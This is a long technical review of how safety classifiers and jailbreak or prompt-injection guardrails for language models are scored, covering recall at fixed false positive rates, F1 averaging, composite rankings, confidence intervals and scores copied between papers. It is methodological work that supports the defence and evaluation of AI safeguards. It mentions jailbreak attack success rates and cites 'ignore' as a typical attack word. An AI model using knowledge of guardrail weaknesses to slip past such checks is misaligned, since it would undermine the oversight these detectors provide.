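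On the XSTest responses, recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero with reasoning and 78.2% without it. The cause appears to be overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Raising the threshold removes false alarms without losing correct detections only if the false alarms have lower scores.

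Part of the gain in accuracy from reasoning may come from the threshold rather than better judgement. On the OpenAI Moderation set, the direct answers had a higher ROC-AUC than the reasoned ones (0.950 against 0.921) but a much lower accuracy (66.6% against 81.4%). A threshold of 0.5 evidently suited the direct answers badly, and tuning it might have removed the advantage of reasoning. Chegini and colleagues don't report accuracy at tuned thresholds.

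They also tested eight models, without fine-tuning them, on the same nine sets: two Llama-3 models, three Qwen2.5 models and three models built for reasoning (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1). With reasoning, average recall at 1% FPR was lower for all eight models, but accuracy was higher for six. QwQ-32B had almost the same accuracy, 80.4% without reasoning and 80.6% with it, but its recall fell from 31.7% to 8.1%.

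In these safety tests, ROC-AUC usually fell too, so readers could have seen from it the problem that accuracy didn't show. ROC-AUC didn't show the problem in the paper's other task, which was to detect answers that a source document doesn't support. The paper used six datasets for this task, including questions about finance and medicine. For Lynx-8B, a model trained for the task, reasoning raised both accuracy (71.9% to 83.0%) and ROC-AUC (0.843 to 0.876), but recall at 1% FPR fell from 46.5% to 35.4%. Reasoning sometimes raised recall at 1% FPR instead, as it did for QwQ-32B on questions about COVID-19 (26.6% to 70.6%).

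Recall at a fixed FPR also depends on how the score is obtained. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, recall at 1% FPR on the safety sets was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. With the same instructions, scores from word probabilities gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. A paper that used only stated confidence would therefore have concluded that reasoning helps at low FPR. Stated confidences take few distinct values, so many items are tied and no threshold can separate them.

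Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered most of what each had lost. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average had an accuracy of 79.2% and a recall of 34.3% at 1% FPR, slightly better than either mode on both measures. Averaging requires running the model twice.

### Detectors of prompt injection

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also found that the ranking of classifiers can depend on the FPR, though their evidence is weaker. They trained detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections on 694 prompts, repeating the training with three random splits of the data, and tested them on three collections from other sources. One collection pairs 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The table compares DeBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned, with a simple classifier that uses only word and word-pair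 frequencies.

| Measure | Word frequencies | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.808 | 0.731 |
| AUPRC | 0.908 | 0.864 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.923 | 0.878 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 23.2% | 35.2% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 75.2% | 64.3% |

In the table, the simple classifier has the larger area under both curves, but DeBERTa catches more attacks when at most 1% or 5% of harmless prompts may be flagged, so the leader can change with the metric. Three runs are too few to establish which detector is better at the 1% limit, because DeBERTa's recall there has a standard deviation of 19 points across the three splits, larger than its 12-point lead.

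The largest collection, with 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts, gives steadier results. The detector with the highest macro-averaged F1 on this collection (0.730) had a recall of only 6.3% at 1% FPR. Another detector, which combined a language model with handwritten rules, had a lower F1 (0.637) but a higher recall at the same FPR (11.8%).

Fixing the FPR did not make results comparable across the three collections. DeBERTa's recall at 1% FPR was 33.7%, 35.2% and 9.8%. Each collection is half attacks and half harmless prompts, so prevalence can't explain the differences. LLM Guard, a public detector that Akinrele and Gowda tested without retraining, did comparatively well on the largest collection but caught no attacks at 1% FPR among the prompts with misleading words. The difficulty of the safe items determines where the threshold has to be, so papers that report recall at 1% FPR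 still need to name the test set.

### How many safe items a low rate requires

With 339 harmless prompts, an FPR of at most 1% allows three false alarms. The threshold must lie above the fourth-highest score among the harmless prompts, and one unusual prompt can move it. Akinrele and Gowda's other test, on prompts from the same sources as the training data, has 40 harmless prompts. One false alarm there gives an FPR of 2.5%, so their "recall at 1% FPR" is recall with no false alarms.

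The Wilson interval, which Baygin and colleagues recommend for proportions, shows how little such small numbers reveal. If a classifier flags a share p of n safe items, the 95% interval for its FPR is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Safe items | False alarms | Observed FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 339 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.3% to 2.6% |
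| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 4,721 | 47 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |

Estimating an FPR of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,600 safe items, and estimating one of 0.1% to within 0.05 points takes about 16,000. Showing only that the FPR is below a limit takes fewer safe items if the classifier flags none of them. About 300 are then enough to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, and about 3,000 are enough to show that it is below 0.1%.

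ToxicChat's test split has 4,721 benign prompts, enough for a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 1%, but a 0.1% limit allows only four false alarms. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few for either limit. Chegini and colleagues' figures for the XSTest responses imply 368 safe items, so their 0.1% FPR limit allows no false alarms on that set. Akinrele and Gowda's 1% limit also allows none on the data they used.

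These numbers hold only if the evaluator did not tune the threshold on the same items and if the items are independent. A classifier tends to get prompts written from the same template all right or all wrong, so 1,600 of them provide less information than 1,600 unrelated requests.

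## Averages and composite scores

Papers usually evaluate a classifier on several test sets, and many reduce the results to one number. "Macro F1" can mean an average over classes, categories of harm or test sets. Composite scores combine detection performance with other qualities, such as speed.

### Averages over classes

In the first section's example, a classifier flags 90 of 100 unsafe prompts and 45 of 900 safe ones. There are at least five ways to calculate an F1 score from those decisions. The last column gives the corresponding scores for a program that flags nothing.

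| Score | Calculation for the classifier | Classifier | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unsafe class | 180 / 235 | 0.766 | 0 |
| Macro F1, mean of the two class F1s | (0.766 + 0.969) / 2 | 0.867 | 0.474 |
| Macro F1, from mean precision (0.828) and mean recall (0.925) | 2 × 0.828 × 0.925 / (0.828 + 0.925) | 0.874 | 0.474 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.1 × 0.766 + 0.9 × 0.969 | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| Micro F1, counts pooled over both classes | 945 / 1,000 | 0.945 | 0.900 |

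Micro F1 over both classes equals accuracy, because every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other.

The two versions of macro F1 are close here, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that they can differ by as much as 0.5 and shows that they can rank classifiers differently. In one of its examples, translated into safety terms, a classifier catches all 100 unsafe prompts but also flags 10,000 of 10,100 safe ones. The mean of its class F1s is 0.02, while the F1 of its mean precision and mean recall is 0.50. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the class F1s, which doesn't give a high score to such lopsided errors. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that use the other version.

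Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the test set:

weighted F1 = Σ (n_c / N) × F1_c

where n_c is the number of items in class c and N is the number of all items. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, chose it as their main metric for comparing 22 moderation systems. They argue that harmless requests are more common in practice and that blocking them makes a system hard to use. But the weights come from the test set, whatever the real traffic looks like, and when most items are safe, a program that flags nothing scores well.

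On a test set with only one class, weighted F1 is the F1 of that class. Several of Kumar and colleagues' test sets appear to have only one class, so "F1" mostly measures how well a classifier passes safe prompts in one of their tables and how well it catches unsafe prompts in the other. Microsoft's Azure service scores 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful prompts. Both scores are consistent with Azure flagging almost nothing in either set.

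The classes in a macro F1 can also be categories of harm. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3 and scored them by the mean F1 over seven categories. A classifier that flags a fraud request as hate speech gets no credit for it. Llama Guard 3-8B has a macro F1 between 0.545 and 0.588 on the three harmful parts of their test data. If any flag counts as a block, the same model has an F1 of 0.846, calculated from their confusion counts for the whole benchmark.

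### Averages over test sets

Three common ways to combine F1 scores from several test sets are to take their plain mean, to average them weighted by the number of items in each set, and to add up the confusion counts and calculate F1 once. Weighting by size can give a very different result from pooling the counts.

In an example from *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz split 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, into four equal parts and scored a text classifier on each.

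| Part | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 | Weight in pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 6/48 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% | 9/48 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% | 21/48 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% | 12/48 |

The plain mean of the parts' F1 scores is 69%, and weighting by size doesn't change it because the parts are equally large. Computing F1 from the pooled counts gives 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 19 + 1), or 58%. Averaging precision and recall across the parts first, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages, gives 73%.

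The last column shows why the pooled score is lower. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of positive items plus the number of flagged items, so pooling weights each part's F1 by that sum. Part 3 gets the most weight because the classifier raised so many false alarms there. The weights therefore depend on the classifier as well as the data, so two classifiers tested on the same sets can have differently weighted averages.

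Papers also differ in whether their averages include test sets with only one class. Goehausen and Sousa report both a pooled F1 and a plain mean over test sets, but leave single-class sets out of the mean. Other papers' averages include SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, where every item is unsafe and F1 tends to be high.

### GuardReasoner's lead under different rules

Liu and colleagues weight their average F1 by the size of each prompt set, because the six sets range from 100 to 2,853 prompts. GuardReasoner-8B's weighted average is 81.09, 3.1 points above WildGuard's 77.99. GPT-4o, prompted to write out its reasoning first (chain of thought, or CoT), scores 78.00, almost the same as WildGuard.

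The table shows how much each set contributes to GuardReasoner's lead. The last two columns multiply the difference in F1 on each set by the set's weight. One column uses the set's share of the 6,987 prompts as the weight, and the other uses one sixth for every set.

| Test set | Prompts | GuardReasoner-8B | WildGuard | GPT-4o with CoT | Contribution to lead over WildGuard, by size | Contribution, equal weights |
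|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 78.79 | 70.80 | 73.43 | +3.26 | +1.33 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 91.86 | 98.90 | 81.98 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 72.00 | 72.10 | 76.78 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Aegis | 359 | 90.18 | 89.40 | 88.24 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.50 | 99.50 | 98.99 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 | 89.17 | 88.90 | 82.75 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
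| Total | 6,987 | | | | +3.11 | +0.32 |

When benchmarks are weighted by size, GuardReasoner leads WildGuard, but it would trail without its advantage on ToxicChat, which has 41% of the weight. HarmBench has only 3%, and GuardReasoner missed about 36 prompts there, while WildGuard missed about 5. With equal weights, those roughly 31 extra misses cancel most of GuardReasoner's advantage on ToxicChat.

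| Rule | GuardReasoner-8B | WildGuard | GPT-4o with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by size | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Equal weights | 86.9 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| Equal weights, without the two all-unsafe sets | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Weighted by size, without ToxicChat | 82.7 | 83.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4o ties with WildGuard when the average is weighted by size, but trails it by 2.9 points under equal weights. Among older models, the original Llama Guard beats Llama Guard 2 by 64.9 to 63.6 when weighted by size, but loses by 71.3 to 76.0 under equal weights.

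Neither weighting by test-set size nor weighting equally is obviously right. A test set's size mostly reflects how much data its makers could collect, and is a poor guide to how informative its F1 score is. ToxicChat has twelve times as many prompts as HarmBench here but only one and a half times as many unsafe ones. Weighting by size also gives the most weight to ToxicChat, and GuardReasoner's training data included 2,801 ToxicChat prompts. Equal weighting counts a 100-prompt set on which most classifiers are nearly perfect as much as a set of thousands. The Qwen team also used equal weights when averaging the scores from each set's better mode. A user who knows which test set resembles their own traffic would do better to look at that set's score.

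Liu and colleagues change their weighting for the overall result, giving equal weight to prompts, responses and refusal detection, although refusal detection has only 13% of the items. The abstract reports that GuardReasoner leads GPT-4o with CoT by 5.74 points, but the averages in the paper, 84.09 and 78.62, differ by 5.47.

The choice of test sets can affect an average as much as their weights do. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose moderation service is among the systems they tested. They don't average scores across their five sets of attacks, but an equally weighted average would put that service first of 22, with 0.935. The service scored a perfect 1.000 on a set of very long prompts that the team assembled itself. Without that set, its average is 0.919 and it ranks tenth.

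### A composite that depends on the competition

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested 13 guardrail set-ups on a Llama 3 chat model and ranked them by one composite score. It combines five quantities, all better when lower:

- the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that still get a fully harmful answer, averaged over nine kinds of attack
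- the share of those attempts that the guardrail lets through
- the delay it adds
- the graphics memory it needs
- its FPR on harmless prompts.

Each quantity is rescaled so that the best system in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and the composite is the plain mean:

sᵢⱼ = (maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ)

Cᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + sᵢ₃ + sᵢ₄ + sᵢ₅) / 5

where xᵢⱼ is system i's result on quantity j. Delay and memory together make up 40% of the score, and false alarms 20%. PromptGuard, a small and fast classifier from Meta, ranks first with 0.83 although it lets through 60% of the attacks. GuardReasoner, used on prompts, has the lowest attack success rate and ranks last because it is slow and needs a lot of memory.

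With no guardrail, the chat model would get a composite score of about 0.68, higher than seven of the 13 guardrails. Its attack success rate of 23.7% rescales to 0.39. It would score 0 for letting every attack through, but about 1 each for delay, memory and false alarms.

The rescaling also makes each score depend on which other systems are in the comparison. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to copies of a prompt and compares the answers, has the worst attack success rate at 30.3%, and the next worst is 23.9%. The table shows the four leading guardrails before and after adding SmoothLLM to the other twelve systems.

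| Guardrail | Attack success | Rescaled, before | Composite, before | Rescaled, after | Composite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 16.3% | 0.73 | 0.810 | 0.83 | 0.830 |
| SelfDefend (intent version) | 15.0% | 0.86 | 0.779 | 0.91 | 0.790 |
| WildGuard, on responses | 15.8% | 0.78 | 0.764 | 0.86 | 0.780 |
| Llama Guard, on responses | 22.5% | 0.13 | 0.729 | 0.46 | 0.794 |

Llama Guard rises from fourth to second without any change in its own results. SmoothLLM's poor result widens the scale, so Llama Guard's 22.5% is no longer near its worst end. Composites from two papers with different sets of competitors therefore can't be compared, even if both use this formula. Wang and colleagues do publish the attack results behind the score, and they advise users to choose according to their own needs.

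### HiveTrace's three levels

HiveTrace runs a leaderboard whose scores don't depend on the competition. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of recall and specificity (the share of safe items passed, or 1 − FPR):

S = 2 × recall × (1 − FPR) / (recall + (1 − FPR))

The classifier in the 1,000-prompt example scores 0.924. Unlike F1, the score would stay the same if unsafe prompts became rarer, and it would be zero for a program that flags every prompt in a dataset with both safe and unsafe prompts.

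The datasets belong to groups, such as jailbreak tests. A group's score is the harmonic mean of its N dataset scores, and the final score is the geometric mean of the M group scores:

S_group = N / (1/S₁ + … + 1/S_N)

S_final = (S_group,1 × … × S_group,M)^(1/M)

HiveTrace uses the harmonic mean so that high scores on easy datasets can't hide a failure on another. Three datasets with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 have a plain mean of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.42. The last step uses the geometric mean, which HiveTrace says penalises imbalance "more strongly", but this is true only in comparison with a plain mean. For two groups with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the plain mean is 0.60, the geometric mean 0.52 and the harmonic mean 0.45, so the last step penalises imbalance less than the earlier steps, which use the harmonic mean.

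The formula for the final score includes only groups with a score above zero. If the leaderboard leaves out groups with a score of zero, a classifier would get a higher final score by scoring zero on a group than by scoring just above zero.

A harmonic mean also gives the most influence to the lowest score, which may be low by chance if the dataset is small. HiveTrace warns that it publishes neither confidence intervals nor sample sizes, so small differences in rank may mean nothing.

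### Sampling error

On SimpleSafetyTests, an F1 of 99.50 means a classifier caught 99 of the 100 prompts, and 98.99 means it caught 98. Llama Guard caught 87, a rate with a 95% Wilson interval from 79% to 92%, so its F1 of 93.0 could plausibly have been anything from 88 to 96 on another 100 prompts of the same kind.

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on such small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a classifier gets all 100 items right, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for accuracy. F1 isn't an average over items, so it needs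 other methods, and they favour Bayesian ones for small sets.

An average can obscure the sampling error in the scores it combines. To save money, Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on only 5% of each test set, with a minimum of 100 items. For ToxicChat, that is about 143 prompts, of which roughly 18 would be unsafe. The F1 score on those prompts still has a weight of 41% in o1-preview's average, the same as if the model had been tested on all 2,853.

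Da Cruz Filho and colleagues are unusual in giving an interval for every score. They used a bootstrap, resampling the test items 1,000 times with replacement and recalculating each metric. The small models in the table were trained on Llama Guard 3-8B's labels.

| Model | Macro F1, reference set (1,176 prompts) | Macro F1, adversarial set (3,000 prompts) | FPR (600 harmless prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
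| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Small DistilBERT | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
| Small Qwen2.5 | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| Word-frequency model | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |

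DistilBERT has the highest score on the adversarial set, but its interval overlaps those of both Llama Guard models, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude only that it matches them. On the reference set, even the word-frequency model's interval overlaps Llama Guard 3-8B's. The small Qwen model raises fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 3-1B, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

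The intervals on the reference set are about six points wide despite its 1,176 prompts, because macro F1 gives each of the seven categories equal weight and the smallest, harmful advice, has only 76 prompts.

One classifier can be better than another even if their intervals overlap. Both judged the same prompts, so a paired test can compare their answers prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one classifier has 20 more correct answers than another on 1,000 prompts. If they differ on 30 prompts, split 25 to 5, chance alone would very rarely produce such a lead (p = 0.0003). If they differ on 200, split 110 to 90, chance could easily produce it (p = 0.18). The accuracies could be the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the lead is due to chance.

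Young used this test alongside the intervals. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) applied it to 30 pairs of classifiers and found 29 clear differences, so sampling error doesn't make every ranking doubtful. The exception was a comparison between the paper's own model and PromptGuard on one dataset (p = 0.076).

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails on agents that operate computers, repeatedly resampled its items and recalculated the difference in accuracy between two models each time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.6 points (±5.9) higher than GPT 5.1. GPT 5.1 scored 3.1 points (±6.2) higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it's unclear which of those two is more accurate.

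Goehausen and Sousa call a comparison "within noise" if a competitor's published score falls inside their own detector's interval. This is better than comparing bare numbers, but it leaves out the sampling error in the competitor's score.

All these intervals account for variation between prompts from the same sources, but not for variation between sources, which medical researchers estimate when they pool studies. GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard ranges from 8.0 points on ToxicChat to −7.0 on HarmBench. If the six test sets were a random sample of the sets Liu and colleagues might have used, the equal-weight lead of 0.3 points would have a 95% interval from about −4.7 to 5.3. The sets were hand-picked, so this interval is only a rough guide, but more prompts from the same six sources would do little to narrow it.

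## Copied results and the obstacles to pooling

Combining results from several papers would cover more sources of test data than any one paper does. But published tables are less independent than they look, because authors often copy the scores of competing classifiers from earlier papers instead of running the classifiers again. A copied score reflects the threshold, instructions and test items used in the earlier paper, which may differ from the new paper's.

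Copying scores can be reasonable. It saves computing time, and a classifier's developers probably know best how to run it. If a commercial service has changed, an old score may be the only evidence about the old version. But readers can allow for the differences only if they know which scores the authors copied and from where.

### Where Google's comparison scores came from

*ShieldGemma* compares Google's classifiers with five others on the OpenAI Moderation set and ToxicChat. The caption of its main table attributes the competitors' results on these sets to the Aegis and Llama Guard papers. The AUPRC figures match those in the Llama Guard paper by Inan and colleagues. But all ten F1 scores are identical to those in the WildGuard paper by Han, Rao and colleagues, which the caption doesn't credit.

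| Classifier | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat | AUPRC, OpenAI Moderation | AUPRC, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Llama Guard | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.761 | 0.471 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.708 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.683 | – | – |
| Apparent source | Han and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Inan and colleagues | Inan and colleagues |

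Neither credited paper could be the source of all the F1 scores. Inan and colleagues give F1 only for Meta's own test set, and Ghosh and colleagues report 0.58 for Llama Guard on ToxicChat, not 0.616.

The caption also describes the F1 scores as optimal, but the copied scores appear to come from each classifier's default verdict. Google's team explains elsewhere that classifiers that don't return probabilities get an ordinary F1. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both return probabilities, so readers would take their scores to be optimal F1s.

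The GPT-4 row seems to combine two versions of the model. Google's team says it ran gpt-4-0613 with its own instructions, which fits the results on Google's own test sets. But the F1 scores on the two public sets are those Han and colleagues obtained from gpt-4-0125-preview with different instructions. ShieldGemma-9B's reported 6.4-point lead over GPT-4 on the public sets is therefore probably over a version that Google's team didn't run.

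The choice of source also affects ShieldGemma-9B's lead over Llama Guard. *ShieldGemma* reports a lead of 10.8 points in average AUPRC, using the original figures for Llama Guard (0.847 and 0.626). Ghosh and colleagues, whose paper it cites, had rerun Llama Guard and found 0.845 and 0.664, which would reduce the lead to 9.0 points.

The two sets of figures also come from different instructions. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard the categories of each test set, while Ghosh and colleagues used Llama Guard's own categories throughout. Google's team gave ShieldGemma OpenAI's definitions on the OpenAI Moderation set but Google's own policy on ToxicChat. The comparison closest to that procedure uses Llama Guard's 0.847 on OpenAI Moderation from Inan and colleagues and its 0.664 on ToxicChat from Ghosh and colleagues, which gives ShieldGemma a lead of 8.9 points.

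The abstract of *ShieldGemma* gives the model's lead over Llama Guard as "+10.8% AU-PRC" and then its lead over WildGuard as "+4.3%", without naming another metric. The second figure is the difference between an optimal F1 and a fixed-threshold F1, but readers would probably take it as AUPRC too. The lead over WildGuard would be 1.8 points with the F1 scores that Liu and colleagues measured for ShieldGemma-9B.

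Copying can also make one measurement look like several. The AUPRC of 0.588 for OpenAI's service on ToxicChat appears in the Llama Guard, Aegis and ShieldGemma papers. In the Aegis paper, Ghosh and colleagues say they took it from the Llama Guard paper. A reader might think that three teams had confirmed the value, and a meta-analyst who included all three reports would count one test three times.

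### Optimal scores in Qwen3Guard's comparison

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists F1 scores for ShieldGemma-9B of 69.4 on ToxicChat and 82.1 on the OpenAI Moderation set, and for ShieldGemma-27B of 72.9 and 80.5. All four are identical to Google's optimal F1 scores. In its evaluation sections, the report gives no source for the competitors' scores and states only that the English tests "generally follow" WildGuard's settings.

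The Qwen team probably copied WildGuard's scores too. The Qwen report shares 11 harm tests with Han and colleagues' WildGuard paper, and WildGuard's F1 on each is the same in both, to the last digit. A new run would probably have changed at least one score.

ShieldGemma's scores on the other five prompt sets don't appear in Google's paper, so the Qwen team must have obtained them another way, perhaps by running the model. ShieldGemma-9B's average of 70.4 therefore seems to combine two optimal F1s with five ordinary ones. Replacing the two optimal scores with those from Liu and colleagues would lower the average to 69.7, a drop far too small to matter in a comparison with Qwen3Guard-8B's 90.0.

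On the OpenAI Moderation set, though, the copied score of 82.1 puts ShieldGemma-9B first, ahead of the Qwen team's own Qwen3Guard-8B, which gets 81.3 in its better mode. With the 78.6 that Liu and colleagues measured for ShieldGemma-9B, Qwen3Guard-8B would have come first, just ahead of NVIDIA's NemoGuard at 81.0.

### How the best F1 limits AUPRC

Arithmetic can sometimes show that two scores don't belong together. If F is the highest F1 that any threshold gives, then at every threshold

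2PR / (P + R) ≤ F

where P is precision and R is recall. Solving for precision gives

P ≤ FR / (2R − F)

whenever R is greater than F/2. Precision can't exceed 1 either, and this limit is the stricter one until recall reaches F / (2 − F). The two limits together form a ceiling over the whole precision-recall curve, so AUPRC can't exceed the area under that ceiling.

The flat part of the ceiling has height 1 and contributes an area of F / (2 − F). Integrating the curved part from R = F / (2 − F) to R = 1 gives

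F(1 − F) / (2 − F) + (F² / 2) × ln(2/F − 1)

The flat part and the first term of the curved part add up to F, which leaves

AUPRC ≤ F + (F² / 2) × ln(2/F − 1)

The limit holds for average precision, which uses the precision at the right-hand end of each recall step, where the ceiling is lowest. The area found by joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines can exceed the limit when the scores take few distinct values.

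The table in *ShieldGemma* lists an F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.588 for OpenAI's service on ToxicChat. If 0.254 were the optimal F1, AUPRC could be at most 0.254 + 0.0323 × 1.93, or about 0.32, so the two figures can't be an optimal F1 and an AUPRC on the same data. An AUPRC of 0.588 requires an optimal F1 of at least 0.46.

The service's default threshold is the most likely explanation. A version from January 2024 had an F1 of 0.614 on ToxicChat with a threshold of 0.02, so the default was probably much too high for this test. The data may also differ, since Han and colleagues used 2,853 annotated prompts, 362 of them harmful, while Inan and colleagues describe ToxicChat as having 10,000 samples.

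The check detects only large mismatches. Llama Guard's F1 of 0.616 and AUPRC of 0.626 on ToxicChat also seem to come from two different papers, but an AUPRC of up to 0.77 is possible with an optimal F1 of 0.616, so the check doesn't flag this pair.

### What a meta-analysis needs

A meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, so it needs a measure of each study's sampling error as well as its score. For a classifier's recall and FPR, both can be calculated from the four confusion counts. Medical researchers use these counts as input to the statistical models that pool studies of diagnostic tests.

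Pooling also assumes that each study adds new data. A new medical study usually has new patients, but papers on safety classifiers mostly reuse the same test sets. If five papers test Llama Guard on the OpenAI Moderation set, they all use the same 522 unsafe items. A recall of 80% on 522 items has a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points. Treating the five results as independent would count those items as 2,610 and wrongly shrink the interval to ±1.5 points. Llama Guard's weights don't change, so differences between the five results would come from the instructions, thresholds and software used in each paper.

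Few of the papers print confusion counts, but readers can often calculate them. In a test set with U unsafe and S safe items, TP and FP determine the other two counts, FN = U − TP and TN = S − FP.

| Scores at one threshold | TP | FP |
|---|---|---|
| Recall R and FPR f | RU | fS |
| Recall R and precision P | RU | RU(1 − P) / P |
| Recall R and F1 F | RU | RU(2/F − 1) − U |
| Accuracy A and F1 F | F(1 − A)(U + S) / (2(1 − F)) | (1 − A)(U + S) − U + TP |
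| F1 F, with no safe items | FU / (2 − F) | 0 |

For instance, the 1,000-prompt example in the first section has an accuracy of 0.945 and an F1 of 0.766. The fourth row of the table converts these back into 90 true positives and 45 false positives.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, explain that two scores are usually needed to recover the four counts. When the class totals are known, two of the counts can still vary freely, and a single score fixes only one relation between them.

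WildGuard's F1 of 70.8 on ToxicChat isn't enough to determine its recall or false positive rate (FPR). On 362 harmful and 2,491 benign prompts, WildGuard could have got that score by catching 55% of the harmful prompts with no false positives, or all of them with an FPR of 12%. Roughly 180 combinations of true and false positives round to the same F1. If Han and colleagues had also reported a recall of 80%, for example, readers could have calculated an FPR of 6.7%.

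An optimal F1 comes from a particular set of counts, but a reader can't recover them without the precision or recall at the same threshold. AUPRC gives even less information about the counts, because it isn't calculated at a single threshold.

### Rebuilding Llama Guard's errors

An appendix to the Llama Guard paper gives precision and recall for five systems on Meta's own prompts, with thresholds set to 0.5. Llama Guard has a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864. Inan and colleagues report 6,769 unsafe and 7,228 safe prompts in the whole dataset, but they don't give these counts for the test set, which is a random quarter of the data.

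If the test split has the same mix as the full dataset, it contains about 1,692 unsafe and 1,807 safe prompts. Llama Guard would then have flagged about 1,462 of the unsafe prompts and, at a precision of 0.880, about 199 of the safe ones, for an FPR of 11.0%.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated false alarms | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 199 | 11% |
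| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | 632 | 35% |
| Azure | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 | 234 | 13% |
| OpenAI's service | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 61 | 3% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 | 83 | 5% |

GPT-4's F1 is only about six points below Llama Guard's, but its estimated FPR is three times as high. OpenAI's service raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard, but its precision is slightly lower because it also caught far fewer unsafe prompts.

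These estimates assume that every system judged every test prompt and that the random split kept the proportions of the full dataset. Chance in the split could plausibly put Llama Guard's FPR anywhere from 10.4% to 11.7%. Rounding in the published precision and recall has a much smaller effect.

### Checking whether scores fit together

Fazekas and Kovács developed tests of whether a paper's published scores could have come from the experiment it describes. For scores from one set of confusion counts, the method goes through the possible counts and keeps those that reproduce every published score after rounding. If none remain, either a score or the description of the experiment must be wrong. The method raises no false alarms because it relies on arithmetic, not statistical inference, but passing the test doesn't prove the scores correct.

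One of their examples has 502 positive and 1,001 negative items split into five folds. This experiment could produce a mean recall of 0.7391, a mean specificity of 0.8741 and a mean accuracy of 0.8290, but not the same recall and specificity with a mean accuracy of 0.8280.

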